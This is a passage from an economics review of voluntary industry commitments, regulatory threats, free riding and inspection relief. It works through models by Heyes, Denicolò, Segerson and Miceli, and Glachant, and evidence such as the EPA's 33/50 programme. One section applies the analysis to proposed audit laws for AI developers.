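Other studies also find little effect on wages. Huber, Abramuszkinová Pavlíková and Basovníková (2017), in *The Impact of CSR Certification on Firm Profitability, Wages and Sales*, examined a few Italian manufacturers that obtained SA8000 certificates in 2009 or 2010. They compared each with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other firms chosen to resemble it before certification, and found no evidence that certification changed wages or profitability. With so few firms, the study could have missed a modest effect. He and Perloff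 (2009), in *Does Customer Auditing Help Chinese Workers?*, studied audits by customers rather than certification. Audited suppliers did not pay their blue-collar workers more, but they were more likely to provide pensions to rural migrant workers. Audits may therefore change some conditions that a study of wages alone would miss.

Buyers also seem to notice whether a supplier enforces its promises. Colwell, Zyphur and Schminke (2011), in *When does Ethical Code Enforcement Matter in the Inter-Organizational Context?*, used data from 158 purchasing managers in three manufacturing industries. They treated a supplier's enforcement of its ethical code as the signal, which is more demanding than just having a code. Buyers were more committed to continuing relationships with suppliers that enforced their codes. The connection was weaker where managers thought switching suppliers would cost too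 much.

These data record purchasing managers' views, which may differ from what their companies later did. A manager who likes a supplier for other reasons may also assume that it enforces its code. The result on switching costs is still useful because it shows a limit on signalling that is unrelated to the signal's honesty. A buyer who believes a supplier is careless but has no alternative can do little with that information.

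### Do firms with low or high compliance costs volunteer?

So far the volunteers have been firms for which good conduct costs little, or at least the signal has worked only when they were. Heyes reached the opposite result in a model published in 2005. Firms in the model decide whether to regulate themselves in an area where the law might later step in, and those with high potential compliance costs do so. By volunteering, they show the regulator that their costs are high and so secure lenient treatment if a rule arrives. *Voluntarism in the Shadow of Coercion* (Heyes 2000) had earlier offered an alternative to the conventional account of voluntary environmental agreements as an exchange of favours.

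Firms with the highest compliance costs could still choose to take on the extra cost of a voluntary commitment, because they would save the most from a lenient rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that a future rule would cost a low-cost firm 2 and a high-cost firm 10, and that volunteering now would lead to a lenient version that costs half as much. Leniency would then save the low-cost firm 1 and the high-cost firm 5. If volunteering costs them 2 and 4 respectively, the low-cost firm would lose 1 by volunteering and the high-cost firm would gain 1.

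A regulator that balances the cost of pollution against the cost of reducing it has a reason to accept this, because it wants less reduction where reduction is expensive. Heyes also concluded that self-regulating firms may perform worse once the rule arrives, because by then they have won lenient treatment and have less reason to make a good impression.

Denicolò describes firms that volunteer because their costs are low and they want tougher regulation. The model has two competing firms and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a cleaner one that costs more. With the cleaner technology, the first firm's unit cost is *θ* and the second firm's is *θ* + *c*, so *c* is the first firm's competitive advantage in complying. The firms know whether *θ* is low or high, but the government doesn't. The government wants to require the cleaner technology only if *θ* is low, and without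 further evidence it is too pessimistic about *θ* to do so. In the first period, the first firm can adopt the cleaner technology voluntarily. The government sees whether it does, then decides whether to make the technology compulsory in the second period.

Compulsion raises both firms' costs, but it raises the rival's costs more. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, *θ* is either 0 or 1/8, *c* is 1/4, and prices and outputs follow a standard model of competition. If each firm's profit without regulation is 100, regulation raises the first firm's profit to 156 when *θ* is low and 127 when it is high. The rival's profit falls to 25 or 14.

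The first firm therefore wants regulation even when *θ* is high, so the government cannot rely on its word alone. Adopting the cleaner technology early costs the firm nothing when *θ* is 0, but when *θ* is 1/8 its first-period profit falls from 100 to 56. Giving up 44 now to gain 27 later is worthwhile only if the second period counts for more than 1.65 times as much as the first, for example because it lasts longer. Below that ratio the equilibrium is separating, meaning that the firm adopts early only if *θ* is low, and the government requires the technology only if the firm has adopted it.

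Above the ratio, a firm with high *θ* has an incentive to imitate one with low *θ*, and the semi-separating outcome appears. If the second period counts for 3.3 times as much as the first, the government responds to early adoption by regulating about half the time. It sometimes imposes a rule whose costs exceed its benefits, because a high-cost firm has misled it by adopting early, and sometimes fails to impose a rule that would have been worthwhile. In a second equilibrium, which Denicolò considers less reasonable, no firm adopts early and the government never regulates.

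In both models, a regulator who believes that compliance is cheap demands more. They differ over whether the volunteer wants that. Two assumptions account for most of the reversal:

- In Denicolò's model one rule applies to the whole industry, and the volunteer gains because the rule hurts a rival more. In the numerical model this requires *c* to be greater than *θ*: the firm's advantage over its rival must exceed its own cost of complying. If the rival could comply just as cheaply, the firm would lose from regulation and would have no reason to encourage it.
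- In Heyes's model volunteers can win lenient treatment. A firm that showed its costs were low would give that up and gain no advantage over a rival in return, so the firms with most to save from leniency volunteer.

Neither model is about auditing, and Denicolò assumes that regulated firms comply. But the basic inspection model can link them to auditing, because firms with high compliance costs need more inspection before they comply. If volunteers are mostly low-cost firms, as in Denicolò's model, the regulator should concentrate its auditors on their rivals once the rule is in force. If volunteers are mostly high-cost firms, as in Heyes's model, the regulator should audit them the most, and giving them lighter audits as part of their lenient treatment would be a mistake. The regulator cannot tell which case it faces just from seeing a firm do more than the law requires.

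A regulator may be able to tell the two apart by how firms respond to the proposed rule. Denicolò's volunteers welcome tougher regulation and may lobby for it. When California adopted stricter gasoline standards in 1992, the refiners' industry association opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base its standards on that product. Denicolò cites a case study by Brown, which found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards, consistent with Arco having gained at its rivals' expense. Similarly, in the mid-1980s DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, left an alliance of chlorofluorocarbon producers and began lobbying for tighter limits on the chemicals.

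Two cases chosen because they fit the theory don't show how common this behaviour is, and Denicolò says that the conditions for it are restrictive. Urpelainen, in *Frontrunners and Laggards*, also models companies that act voluntarily to induce regulation. The model is meant partly to explain why estimates of compliance costs tend to be higher before a rule is made than afterwards. Heyes's account would be supported by evidence that volunteers' performance declines once a rule takes effect. A regulator that stopped auditing these companies when they volunteered would struggle to detect such a decline.

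### How a regulator differs from a buyer

Some of the most encouraging results about signalling concern buyers and suppliers, but a buyer can take its business elsewhere. Colwell and colleagues' result on switching costs suggests that signals lose influence as switching becomes more expensive, and a regulator can't replace a careless firm with a careful one at all. It can close a plant or withdraw a licence, but it will rarely take such drastic measures against a firm that has merely fallen short of a voluntary promise.

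A buyer can also reward good conduct with larger orders or higher prices. This lets it combine a larger reward with a stricter audit, which makes truthful reports possible in Lu and Tomlin's model. A regulator that can offer only relief from auditing has to give up some of its checking to encourage firms to volunteer.

A buyer's interests, however, may differ from the public's. In Lu and Tomlin's model, the buyer loses money when violations become public, and supplier self-assessments may or may not reduce the social damage from violations. Suppliers can also refuse a buyer's audit by giving up the order, whereas a regulator with the legal authority can inspect firms that have made no commitments, and so depends less on signals.

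Voluntary commitments and mandatory audit can work together. *Labour Law Compliance and Human Resources Management Innovation* studied factories in the Better Factories Cambodia programme and found higher average compliance among those with a reputation-sensitive buyer. After the programme stopped publishing individual factories' violations, compliance improved more slowly in factories with such a buyer and declined in those without one, though not to its starting level. The researchers considered this consistent with outside enforcement complementing buyers' own efforts.

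Regulators with money to offer can also make an audit a condition of receiving it, as buyers do. Denmark required firms to undergo an energy audit to qualify for a lower carbon tax. Firms that volunteered paid less tax but faced more auditing, which gave firms with something to hide a reason to stay out.

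## Commitments made under the threat of mandatory rules

Denmark rewarded firms that made voluntary commitments with a lower tax. A government can also reward such firms by not imposing a rule, as Germany did in 1996 when it held back two ordinances after industry promised to save energy. Such firms face a background threat, the chance that a mandatory rule will follow if they don't act voluntarily or if their efforts fail.

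Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, argues that a threatened firm compares a voluntary commitment with the law it would otherwise face, rather than with doing nothing. It may therefore agree to something expensive if the law would have cost it even more. This argument counters a suspicion, often held by critics of voluntary schemes, that firms volunteer only for what costs them little.

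### Bargaining in place of a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled a regulator and a single firm negotiating over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, a law passes with a fixed probability. Each side accepts an agreement only if it expects to do at least as well as it would without one.

The same reasoning applies to other rules, such as mandatory audits. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit law has a 40% chance of passing and would cost a firm $10 million in auditors' fees, staff time and the safety measures that auditors would insist on. Without an agreement, the firm's expected cost is $4 million. A risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about average costs, would therefore spend up to $4 million on a commitment that removes the threat. A firm that fears the worst case would spend more.

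The regulator will accept a voluntary commitment only if it benefits society at least as much, on average, as trying to pass the law would. Suppose that every $1 million the firm spends prevents $3 million of harm, whether the spending is required by law or promised voluntarily. The law would prevent $30 million of harm, but it would cost the firm $10 million to comply and the government $5 million to write and enforce, leaving society $15 million better off. With a 40% chance of passing, it is worth $6 million on average. A voluntary commitment costs the government nothing in this example, so each $1 million of spending leaves society $2 million better off, and the regulator will accept any commitment of $3 million or more.

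Both sides therefore prefer any commitment between $3 million and $4 million to waiting for the legislature. Where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power. They will settle on $4 million if the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, $3 million if the firm can, and $3.5 million if they split the gains equally.

| Chance that the law passes | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts | Harm the commitment prevents |
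|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.5 million | $2 million | $4.5 million to $6 million |
| 40% | $3 million | $4 million | $9 million to $12 million |
| 80% | $6 million | $8 million | $18 million to $24 million |

Both limits rise when a law is more likely. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that a stronger threat generally leads to more pollution control. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but a firm with most of the bargaining power may still get the regulator to accept less.

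In the single-firm model, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. In the example, it exists because an agreement saves the government the $5 million that the law would cost it. Without that saving, the regulator's minimum would rise to $4 million and the range would shrink to a single point. Blackman, Lyon and Sisto (2006), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements When Regulatory Capacity Is Weak*, object that Segerson and Miceli's agreements are always desirable largely because the model assumes they reduce such transaction costs.

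### Firms that act before anyone campaigns

Firms don't have to negotiate with anybody. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, they choose their own voluntary effort, and citizens then decide whether a campaign for a law is worth what it would cost them. Firms can do just enough to make the campaign a waste of money. This is pre-emption by self-regulation, voluntary action that prevents or weakens a mandatory rule. (Lawyers also use "pre-emption" for the unrelated doctrine by which federal law overrides state law.)

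Suppose the same audit law, which would prevent $30 million of harm, has its 40% chance of passing only if citizens spend $9 million campaigning for it. The campaign would gain them $12 million on average, so they go ahead. But if the firm has already prevented $7.5 million of harm, the law would prevent only another $22.5 million. The average gain from campaigning then falls to $9 million, which no longer exceeds the cost. Preventing that $7.5 million of harm costs the firm $2.5 million, less than it would have spent after negotiating with the regulator.

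The citizens are still better off. Campaigning would have gained them $12 million on average and cost them $9 million, for a net gain of $3 million. The firm's voluntary effort gives them $7.5 million at no cost. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, defends pre-emption on similar grounds in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). He argues that citizens who find the industry's efforts inadequate can still press for a law, using the political resources they have saved.

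This defence requires that citizens know what the firm has done. If the firm prevents $1 million of harm but persuades them that it has prevented $7.5 million, they don't campaign and are left with a benefit of $1 million. Campaigning would have left them with $3.6 million on average. They also lose if the firm drops its effort once legislators have moved on to other business and a second campaign would be harder than the first.

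Even a sincere firm may do very little when campaigning is expensive. If campaigning costs $11 million instead of $9 million, the firm needs to prevent only $2.5 million of harm to deter citizens from campaigning, and above $12 million it needs to do nothing. Pre-emption therefore gives the least protection to people who find it hardest to organise. It raises welfare when the voluntary effort is real and lasting and the political fight would have been expensive, but it may leave the public with too little protection when outsiders can't see the effort or can't afford to fight.

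The American version of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, fits this account. After a leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the industry's trade association found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco companies. The association made membership conditional on joining the programme. Lyon lists forestalling excessive government intervention as one of the programme's key aims and quotes a former president of the association calling it "the industry's franchise to operate".

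More systematic evidence comes from a study of toxic chemical releases by Maxwell and colleagues. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat increased. But conservationists are also customers, neighbours and employees, and firms may have been responding to them in those roles.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Wanting a law less after an industry has improved can be reasonable, and Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts this response. It is harmful if people give up more protection than the programme provides, which is easier to do when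 they can't measure what it provides.

### Free riding when the threat covers a whole industry

If a threatened law would apply to every firm in an industry, one firm's promise can help its competitors avoid the law too, so each firm would rather that the others paid. Segerson and Miceli concluded that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that an agreement can survive free-riding, though at a higher total cost.

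They illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of $100. Cutting 2 units costs a firm $4, and cutting 4 units costs it $16. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the firms miss this target, the regulator will impose a tax of $4 a unit. Each firm would then cut 2 units and pay tax on the remaining 8.

| What the firms do | Profit of one firm | Profit of the other |
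|---|---|---|
| Each cuts 2 units voluntarily | $96 | $96 |
| One cuts 4 units, the other cuts nothing | $84 | $100 |
| Neither volunteers, and the tax follows | $64 | $64 |

A firm does better by cutting nothing if it expects its rival to volunteer, earning $100 instead of $96, but by making the whole cut alone if it expects its rival to do nothing, earning $84 instead of $64. In equilibrium, exactly one firm volunteers. Its cut meets the target but costs $16, while splitting the cut equally would have cost the two firms $8 between them.

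The same reasoning applies to ten such firms that must cut 20 units between them. Four firms volunteer, cut 5 units each and earn $75, while the other six cut nothing and earn $100. None of the four would gain by leaving, because the remaining three would have to cut almost 7 units each, which would cost them more than the tax. They would abandon the voluntary cut, and all ten firms would earn $64. The voluntary cut costs $100 in total, compared with $40 if all ten firms cut equally.

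Dawson and Segerson's general model always has an equilibrium in which the smallest group of firms that can profitably volunteer meets the target. It may also have one in which nobody volunteers, because no firm would gain by meeting the target alone. They expect firms to avoid this second outcome, since it leaves none of them better off. Kim and Moschini are more favourable still. In *Emission Control by Voluntary Agreements*, they find that agreements improve welfare compared with other policies, despite free riding, in markets with few competitors and environmentally minded customers.

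These results assume that pollution adds up across firms. A river is equally clean whether four factories cut 5 units each or ten cut 2, so one firm's extra effort makes up for another's neglect. Safety often doesn't add up this way. If four chemical plants take twice the usual care, a fifth is still just as likely to explode. Where the danger comes mainly from the most careless firm, a commitment that does nothing about free riders leaves most of the danger in place, and the average level of effort overstates how much safety it provides.

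### Lobbying and broken agreements

Segerson and Miceli take the chance of a law as given. But a firm that would pay to avoid a law might also pay to weaken it. In Glachant's model, the legislator threatening the law cares about both public welfare and campaign contributions, and the polluter offers contributions in return for a weaker law.

Suppose cutting pollution by *B* units is worth *B* to society and costs the firm *B*²/200. The best cut for society is then 100 units. If the legislator weights public welfare at 0.6 and contributions at 0.4, the law under Glachant's formulas requires a cut of 60 units. The firm would spend 18 on the cut and 12 on contributions, for a total of 30. It would therefore accept an agreement to cut up to 77 units, which also costs about 30 but requires no contributions. The regulator prefers any cut between 60 and 77 units to the law. Lobbying keeps the cut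 below 100 units, but its expense makes the firm willing to cut more than the weakened law would require.

That conclusion holds only if the firm keeps its word. Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so the regulator can punish a firm for breaking one only by asking for the law afterwards. The firm then bears the law's cost of 30 later rather than now. If it counts next-period costs at 90% of today's, it will keep an agreement that costs up to 27, which gives a cut of about 73 units. If it counts them at only 50%, it will keep an agreement that costs up to 15, which gives a cut of about 55 units, and the regulator would have done better with the law.

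An impatient firm will sign almost any agreement, because signing it and then breaking it postpones the law. Glachant (2004) finds that when the regulator does not know how patient a firm is, agreements no longer always improve on the law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) had found that a welfare-improving agreement always emerges when an environmental lobby competes with a polluters' lobby. The 2004 paper confirms that result for perfectly enforced agreements, so weak enforcement is what overturns it.

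When legislators are easier to lobby, the law is weaker, so an agreement can improve on it more. But a weaker law is also a weaker punishment for breaking the agreement. Agreements therefore improve most on the law when legislators are somewhat, but not extremely, open to lobbying.

### Threats that nobody takes seriously

Some scholars argue that voluntary programmes work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) starts from this claim and reviews the theory and evidence. It considers threats separately from financial incentives because threats raise problems that payments don't. For example, firms may not believe the threat.

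*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* describes American climate programmes that had hardly any threat behind them. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax. Business associations had already begun organising a coalition of about 1,400 lobbies against the idea, and the administration dropped it by June. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. The researchers interviewed current and former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and none named a regulatory threat as an important reason for such programmes. Companies joined for the benefits. Johnson & Johnson, for example, received case studies, technical seminars and free software for estimating energy savings.

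These programmes are weak evidence of what a credible threat can achieve, and averaging their results with those of agreements made to avoid a law would probably underestimate that threat's effect. Regulators elsewhere have been able to make stronger threats. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that policymaking in Japan and European countries allows regulators to use the prospect of stricter rules to encourage firms to join voluntary programmes.

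A government programme that rewards volunteers can weaken the threat. Lyon points out in *Regulation* that an industry has more reason to fight a bill if it expects a subsidised voluntary programme to follow the bill's defeat. Suppose the firm facing the $10 million audit law expected $2 million in subsidies if the law failed. It would have $12 million at stake in the vote instead of $10 million. The most it would spend on its own commitment would fall from $4 million to $2.8 million, because the bill's failure would now bring it money.

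### Voluntary and mandatory measures as one package

A regulator can try to make its threat more believable by announcing the penalty together with the voluntary target. In Segerson and Wu's model of farm runoff, farmers know from the start that missing the target will bring a permanent tax on pollution in the water. Whether this works depends on what the regulator would tax.

A farmer might have to spend $10,000 a year to meet the target. If the tax applies only to pollution above the target, he can save $10,000 by ignoring the target for the first year, then meet it every year after that and pay no tax. The voluntary period has then only delayed his compliance by a year.

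To remove this temptation, the tax must also charge for some pollution below the target, so that a farmer who complies late keeps on paying. At an interest rate of 5%, saving $10,000 once is worth the same as $500 a year for ever. If the tax rate is $100 per unit of pollution, the tax has to start at least 5 units below the target. In general, the gap must be at least

*rC*/*t*

where *r* is the interest rate, *C* the yearly cost of meeting the target and *t* the tax rate per unit.

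With several farmers, the same gap allows free riding. A farmer who would pay tax even after meeting the target is willing to do more than his share to avoid the tax, so his neighbours can do less than theirs. The farmers may also all do nothing if none would find it worthwhile to meet the target alone.

Segerson and Wu show that a retroactive tax solves both problems. If the tax also covers the voluntary period, farmers no longer save a year's costs by ignoring the target, so the government doesn't need to charge for pollution below it. In the only remaining equilibrium, each farmer does their share of the cuts that meet the target at the lowest total cost. But governments usually can't apply taxes retroactively. An audit law might come closer to doing so by letting auditors examine records from the voluntary period, although courts and legislators may consider it unfair to punish firms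 for conduct that was legal at the time.

Segerson and Wu assume that the regulator would really impose the tax, which they consider reasonable if learning about each farm costs little compared with the benefit of the tax. They also assume that the threat continues after the farmers have met the target, because otherwise farmers would have no reason to keep spending money. Segerson's earlier version of the package, from 1998, adds a subsidy to the threat. If the threat is credible, the regulator can offer every farm the same subsidy rate and still get the cheapest combination of measures, without knowing anything about individual farms.

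### Agreements that give regulators time to build

In many developing countries, regulators can't enforce existing law. Blackman and colleagues argue that voluntary agreements may still be useful there, because a grace period followed by heavier penalties can persuade both firms and local regulators to invest. This departs from the usual theory, which seems to rule out such agreements when regulators have no credible threat to bargain with.

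The model covers two periods and includes an industry, a local regulator that must set up its own monitoring, and a federal regulator that may become able to enforce the rules. Without an agreement, if the industry thinks enforcement is unlikely, it invests little at first and adds more only if enforcement begins. With an agreement, there are no penalties in the first period, so the industry does not invest during that period. But penalties in the second period are higher, and by then the federal regulator has had two chances to become able to enforce the rules. If it has a 20% chance in each period, the chance that it can enforce them by the second is 36%.

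The same arithmetic applies to the local regulator. Suppose that a monitoring office costs 5 and that the federal government would fine the local regulator 10 for failing to set one up. With a 20% chance that the federal government can collect, the expected fine is 2, which isn't enough on its own to justify the office. If the agreement raises the fine to 30 and the chance of collection is 36%, the expected fine is 10.8, so the local regulator sets up the office. The voluntary agreement then increases the capacity for inspection.

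In Blackman and colleagues' simulations, agreements improved welfare only when the federal regulator's chance of becoming effective was at most 20% to 25% in each period. Above that, the investment lost during the grace period outweighed the later gain. When agreements improved welfare, they typically lowered industry profits, so the regulator might have to offer technical help or subsidies to get firms to sign.

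The argument depends heavily on the assumption that penalties can rise. Blackman and colleagues think politicians will tolerate harsher penalties against firms that have publicly broken a well-known agreement, but their own examples give little support for this. Leather tanneries in León, Mexico, signed four successive agreements, each of which gave them two to four years without fines, and mostly ignored them all. Signing a fourth agreement after breaking three suggests that the earlier failures had not led to a crackdown. In Colombia, firms did almost nothing to comply with a sample of 13 agreements. A national agreement in Brazil did better, with significant reductions in benzene emissions from the metal and petrochemical industries.

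### When the threatened rule is an audit

These models deal with pollution limits and taxes. An audit law, such as legislators have proposed for AI developers, differs from both because its cost to a firm depends on what auditors would find. Avoiding such a law, like getting relief from audits, is worth most to careless firms. Suppose the law would cost any firm $10 million, and a careless firm another $15 million in penalties. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, a careful firm would spend up to $4 million on a commitment that prevents it, and a careless firm up to $10 million. A larger offer may therefore mean that auditors would find more problems at the firm.

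A commitment can replace an audit law only while the law remains possible, because a firm will spend nothing to avoid a law that can't pass. Legislators can maintain the threat by setting a date to reconsider the law. They can also use the voluntary period to develop audit standards and train auditors, since firms have little to fear from an audit law that nobody is qualified to carry out. Blackman and colleagues want a grace period to produce monitoring offices for the same reason.

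The threat of a law can enforce a voluntary commitment only if someone can tell when the commitment has failed. In Segerson and Wu's model, measured pollution in the water triggers the tax. A promise to prevent rare disasters provides no such measurement. An audit would supply the missing evidence, but the industry offered the commitment to avoid being audited.

Suppose the firm has promised to spend $3 million a year on safety. If somebody discovers that it hasn't, the audit law is certain to pass and will cost the firm $10 million. Otherwise, no law will pass. The firm keeps its promise only if the chance of discovery is at least 30%. If the breach would be discovered only through an accident or a former employee, and the chance of that is 10%, the firm will not keep a promise that costs more than $1 million.

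In this example, a limited outside review could be enough if it had at least a 30% chance of exposing a broken promise, and a regulator could postpone the full audit regime for firms that accepted one. The commitment would then replace most of the auditing that the law would have required, but it would still depend on the limited review. Germany's 1996 energy agreement was similar in that an institute's monitoring took the place of an ordinance on energy audits, though the threat gave industry no reason to do more than meet its targets.

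## Whether regulators inspect volunteers less

Inspection relief means fewer or lighter government inspections for firms that have made voluntary commitments. Some agencies offer it openly and others deny giving it. Economists have looked for it mostly by counting pollution inspections before and after firms joined a voluntary programme.

Regulators may inspect volunteers less as a reward for volunteering. But the volunteers may be firms that inspectors would have visited less anyway, for example because they had just modernised their plants. The better studies try to separate these explanations by following the same plants over time and comparing them with similar plants that didn't volunteer.

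### Inspecting firms by their record

In 1992 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "responsive regulation," in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves on to warnings and penalties only if a firm fails to cooperate. The regulator also inspects cooperative firms less, because a firm that faces the same scrutiny whatever it does has less reason to cooperate.

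A few years earlier, the economist Winston Harrington had used a similar idea to explain how regulators could get firms to behave well when pollution fines are small and rare. According to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008), Harrington argued that regulators concentrate on firms with bad records, and that other firms behave well even though the penalties for their own violations are low.

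In an invented example, complying costs a plant $30,000 a year. If it doesn't comply, inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it and fining it $50,000. The expected fine is only $10,000, so the plant violates. Suppose the regulator also puts plants caught violating on a watch list for three years, and the extra visits cost each plant $40,000 a year in staff time and lost production. Getting caught now costs $170,000, so violating costs $34,000 on average and the plant complies. If the inspection rate for plants with clean records fell from 20% to below about 18%, the plant would go back to violating.

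In American air pollution enforcement, repeat offenders face higher fines and closer scrutiny. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated that ending this kind of escalation would raise the damage from emissions by 164% if overall fines stayed constant. A regulator could offset some of that increase by fining every violator more. The estimate is evidence for treating firms differently based on their past violations, but not for doing so based on their promises.

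### When a commitment makes compliance cheaper

A model published by John Maxwell and Christopher Decker in 2006 gives regulators a reason to inspect a firm less even when it has only just made a promise and has no record of keeping it. The firm must have made an investment that lowers its cost of complying, such as better equipment, a maintenance programme or a system of internal audits.

In the basic inspection model, a plant that would spend $200,000 a year on complying and faces a $1 million penalty for a violation complies only if the chance of detection is at least 20%. If new equipment cuts the yearly cost to $100,000, a 10% chance is enough, so the regulator can inspect half as often and still get compliance.

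The prospect of fewer inspections also gives the plant a reason to buy the equipment. Say the equipment costs $105,000 a year and saves $100,000 in compliance costs, and each inspection costs the plant $100,000 in staff time, tests and lost production. The compliance savings alone don't cover the cost of the equipment, but cutting the inspection rate from 20% to 10% saves another $10,000 on average, so the plant buys it. It would not if the regulator had fixed one inspection rate in advance for every plant. Maxwell and Decker found that firms invest more when the regulator responds to their investments, although the extra investment is not always worthwhile for society.

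Toffel and Short object that the model assumes the regulator can observe the investment perfectly. A real firm might set up an internal monitoring system and ignore what it finds, or lack the competence to run it. The model also doesn't justify a complete exemption. The plant in the example needs a 10% chance of inspection to keep it compliant, since complying still costs it $100,000 a year.

### Do cleaner plants get fewer visits?

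Decker (2005), in *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?*, studied four American manufacturing industries that inspectors visited often. In two of them, state regulators made fewer inspections at plants that reported lower toxic releases per unit of output. A plant's compliance record also influenced how often inspectors came. In the pulp and paper industry, plants with a larger share of their state's manufacturing jobs received fewer inspections.

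These results are mixed, and they concern low pollution rather than commitments. A plant that had always been clean would count the same as one that had recently chosen to clean up. Inspectors may also have had other reasons to visit the cleaner plants less often, such as newer equipment.

Evidence from Mexico also suggests that inspectors target plants based on their compliance records. Chakraborti (2022), in *Environmental deterrence in developing countries*, tracked 3,436 major polluters from 2004 to 2015 and found that regulators targeted those that were significantly out of compliance. Chakraborti estimated that one additional serious violation under the toxic chemicals programme raised a plant's chance of an inspection by seven percentage points.

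Regulators can also reward good firms without checking them less. Innes and Sam cite a 2003 study by Decker that found evidence that American regulators issued permits for new construction faster to firms with better environmental records. Faster permits do not reduce the regulator's information about what a firm is doing.

### The 33/50 program

The EPA's 33/50 program is a closer test of how regulators respond to a promise, because its targets for cutting toxic chemicals were not enforceable. The EPA invited 10,167 firms between 1991 and 1995, and 1,294 accepted. To join, a firm had to file a plan to reduce its emissions, and more than 82% of members set specific targets. The EPA described the program as "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from normal enforcement and other firms would get no special scrutiny.

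Innes and Sam tested that claim with records of Clean Air Act inspections from 1989 to 1995 at 1,257 plants belonging to 319 manufacturing firms. In the unadjusted figures, inspections shifted slightly away from members.

| Plants inspected at least once in a year | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by firms that joined | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Owned by firms that did not join | 25.4% | 28.2% |

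The average number of inspections per plant, however, rose by about the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam argue that members' inspections would have risen more without the programme, because members were much larger (34,000 employees on average, compared with 5,000 for non-members) and inspectors in those years increasingly targeted large firms. Most of the evidence that joining reduced inspections therefore comes from statistical models that adjust for firm size, past violations, local air quality and other differences.

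In one of these models, membership had reduced the number of inspections by 37% by 1995. In another, it had reduced a plant's chance of being inspected in a year by 26%. The chance of an enforcement action, which can range from a notice of violation to a criminal charge, fell by 44%. The reduction in inspections began only in 1993, and the first model's 1994 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

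These figures exclude the inspections that members avoided by polluting less, which Innes and Sam estimate at roughly another 6%. Inspectors therefore seem to have rewarded membership itself as well as lower pollution.

Whether a cut of this size does any harm depends on how close plants are to violating. If inspectors visit 30% of plants a year and always detect violations, a 26% cut in inspections lowers the chance of detection to about 22%. A plant that complies whenever that chance is at least 20% will keep complying, while one that needs a 25% chance will stop.

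### Why firms joined 33/50

In the two years before 33/50 began, regulators took enforcement action against 42% of the firms that later joined and 10% of those that stayed out. Much of this gap reflects size, since larger firms have more plants to inspect. But after adjusting for size and other characteristics, Innes and Sam found that an earlier enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

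This is the pattern one would see if firms expected relief from inspection despite the EPA's denial, since those under the most scrutiny had the most to gain. Regulators also have reason not to treat membership as a sign of care, because any reward of less checking, including this one, attracts firms with something to fear from inspectors.

It also makes the size of the relief harder to estimate. Inspections often cluster after a problem and then decline, so a firm that joined just after a problem would have received fewer visits later even if it hadn't joined. Innes and Sam adjust for earlier violations and enforcement actions, and they found no evidence that unmeasured differences between members and other firms distorted the inspection results. But their tests can miss such distortions, so I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

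Researchers disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Innes and Sam estimate that it cut members' releases of the targeted chemicals by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the reduction at less than 19%, and a 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna found that the effect disappeared once they allowed for trends over time.

This dispute matters more to a government deciding whether to run such a programme than to an inspector deciding where to go next. If members are cleaner, it may make sense to visit them less, even if they would have become cleaner without the programme. In any case, releases of these chemicals do not measure compliance with the Clean Air Act, which is what the inspectors were checking.

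Innes and Sam also found that plants in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, received fewer inspections but more enforcement actions. They attribute this to regulators relying partly on local environmentalists to watch polluters. If so, inspectors were responding to outside scrutiny of a firm as well as to the firm's own efforts.

### Firms that report their own violations

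Since 1995 the EPA has offered to reduce or waive penalties for firms that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it, usually correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The firm must also commit to keep monitoring its own compliance systematically. The offer excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations ranging from late paperwork to missing pollution controls.

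The EPA said that internal audits didn't replace its inspections, but acknowledged that a facility known to audit itself might be a lower priority. However, a former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", and one of its inspectors said that a facility making mistakes in one area was probably making them in others.

Toffel and Short note that firms are more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. In their 2008 paper, they therefore matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed a violation. Toffel and Short followed the facilities for up to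 five years afterwards and compared each with its own earlier record.

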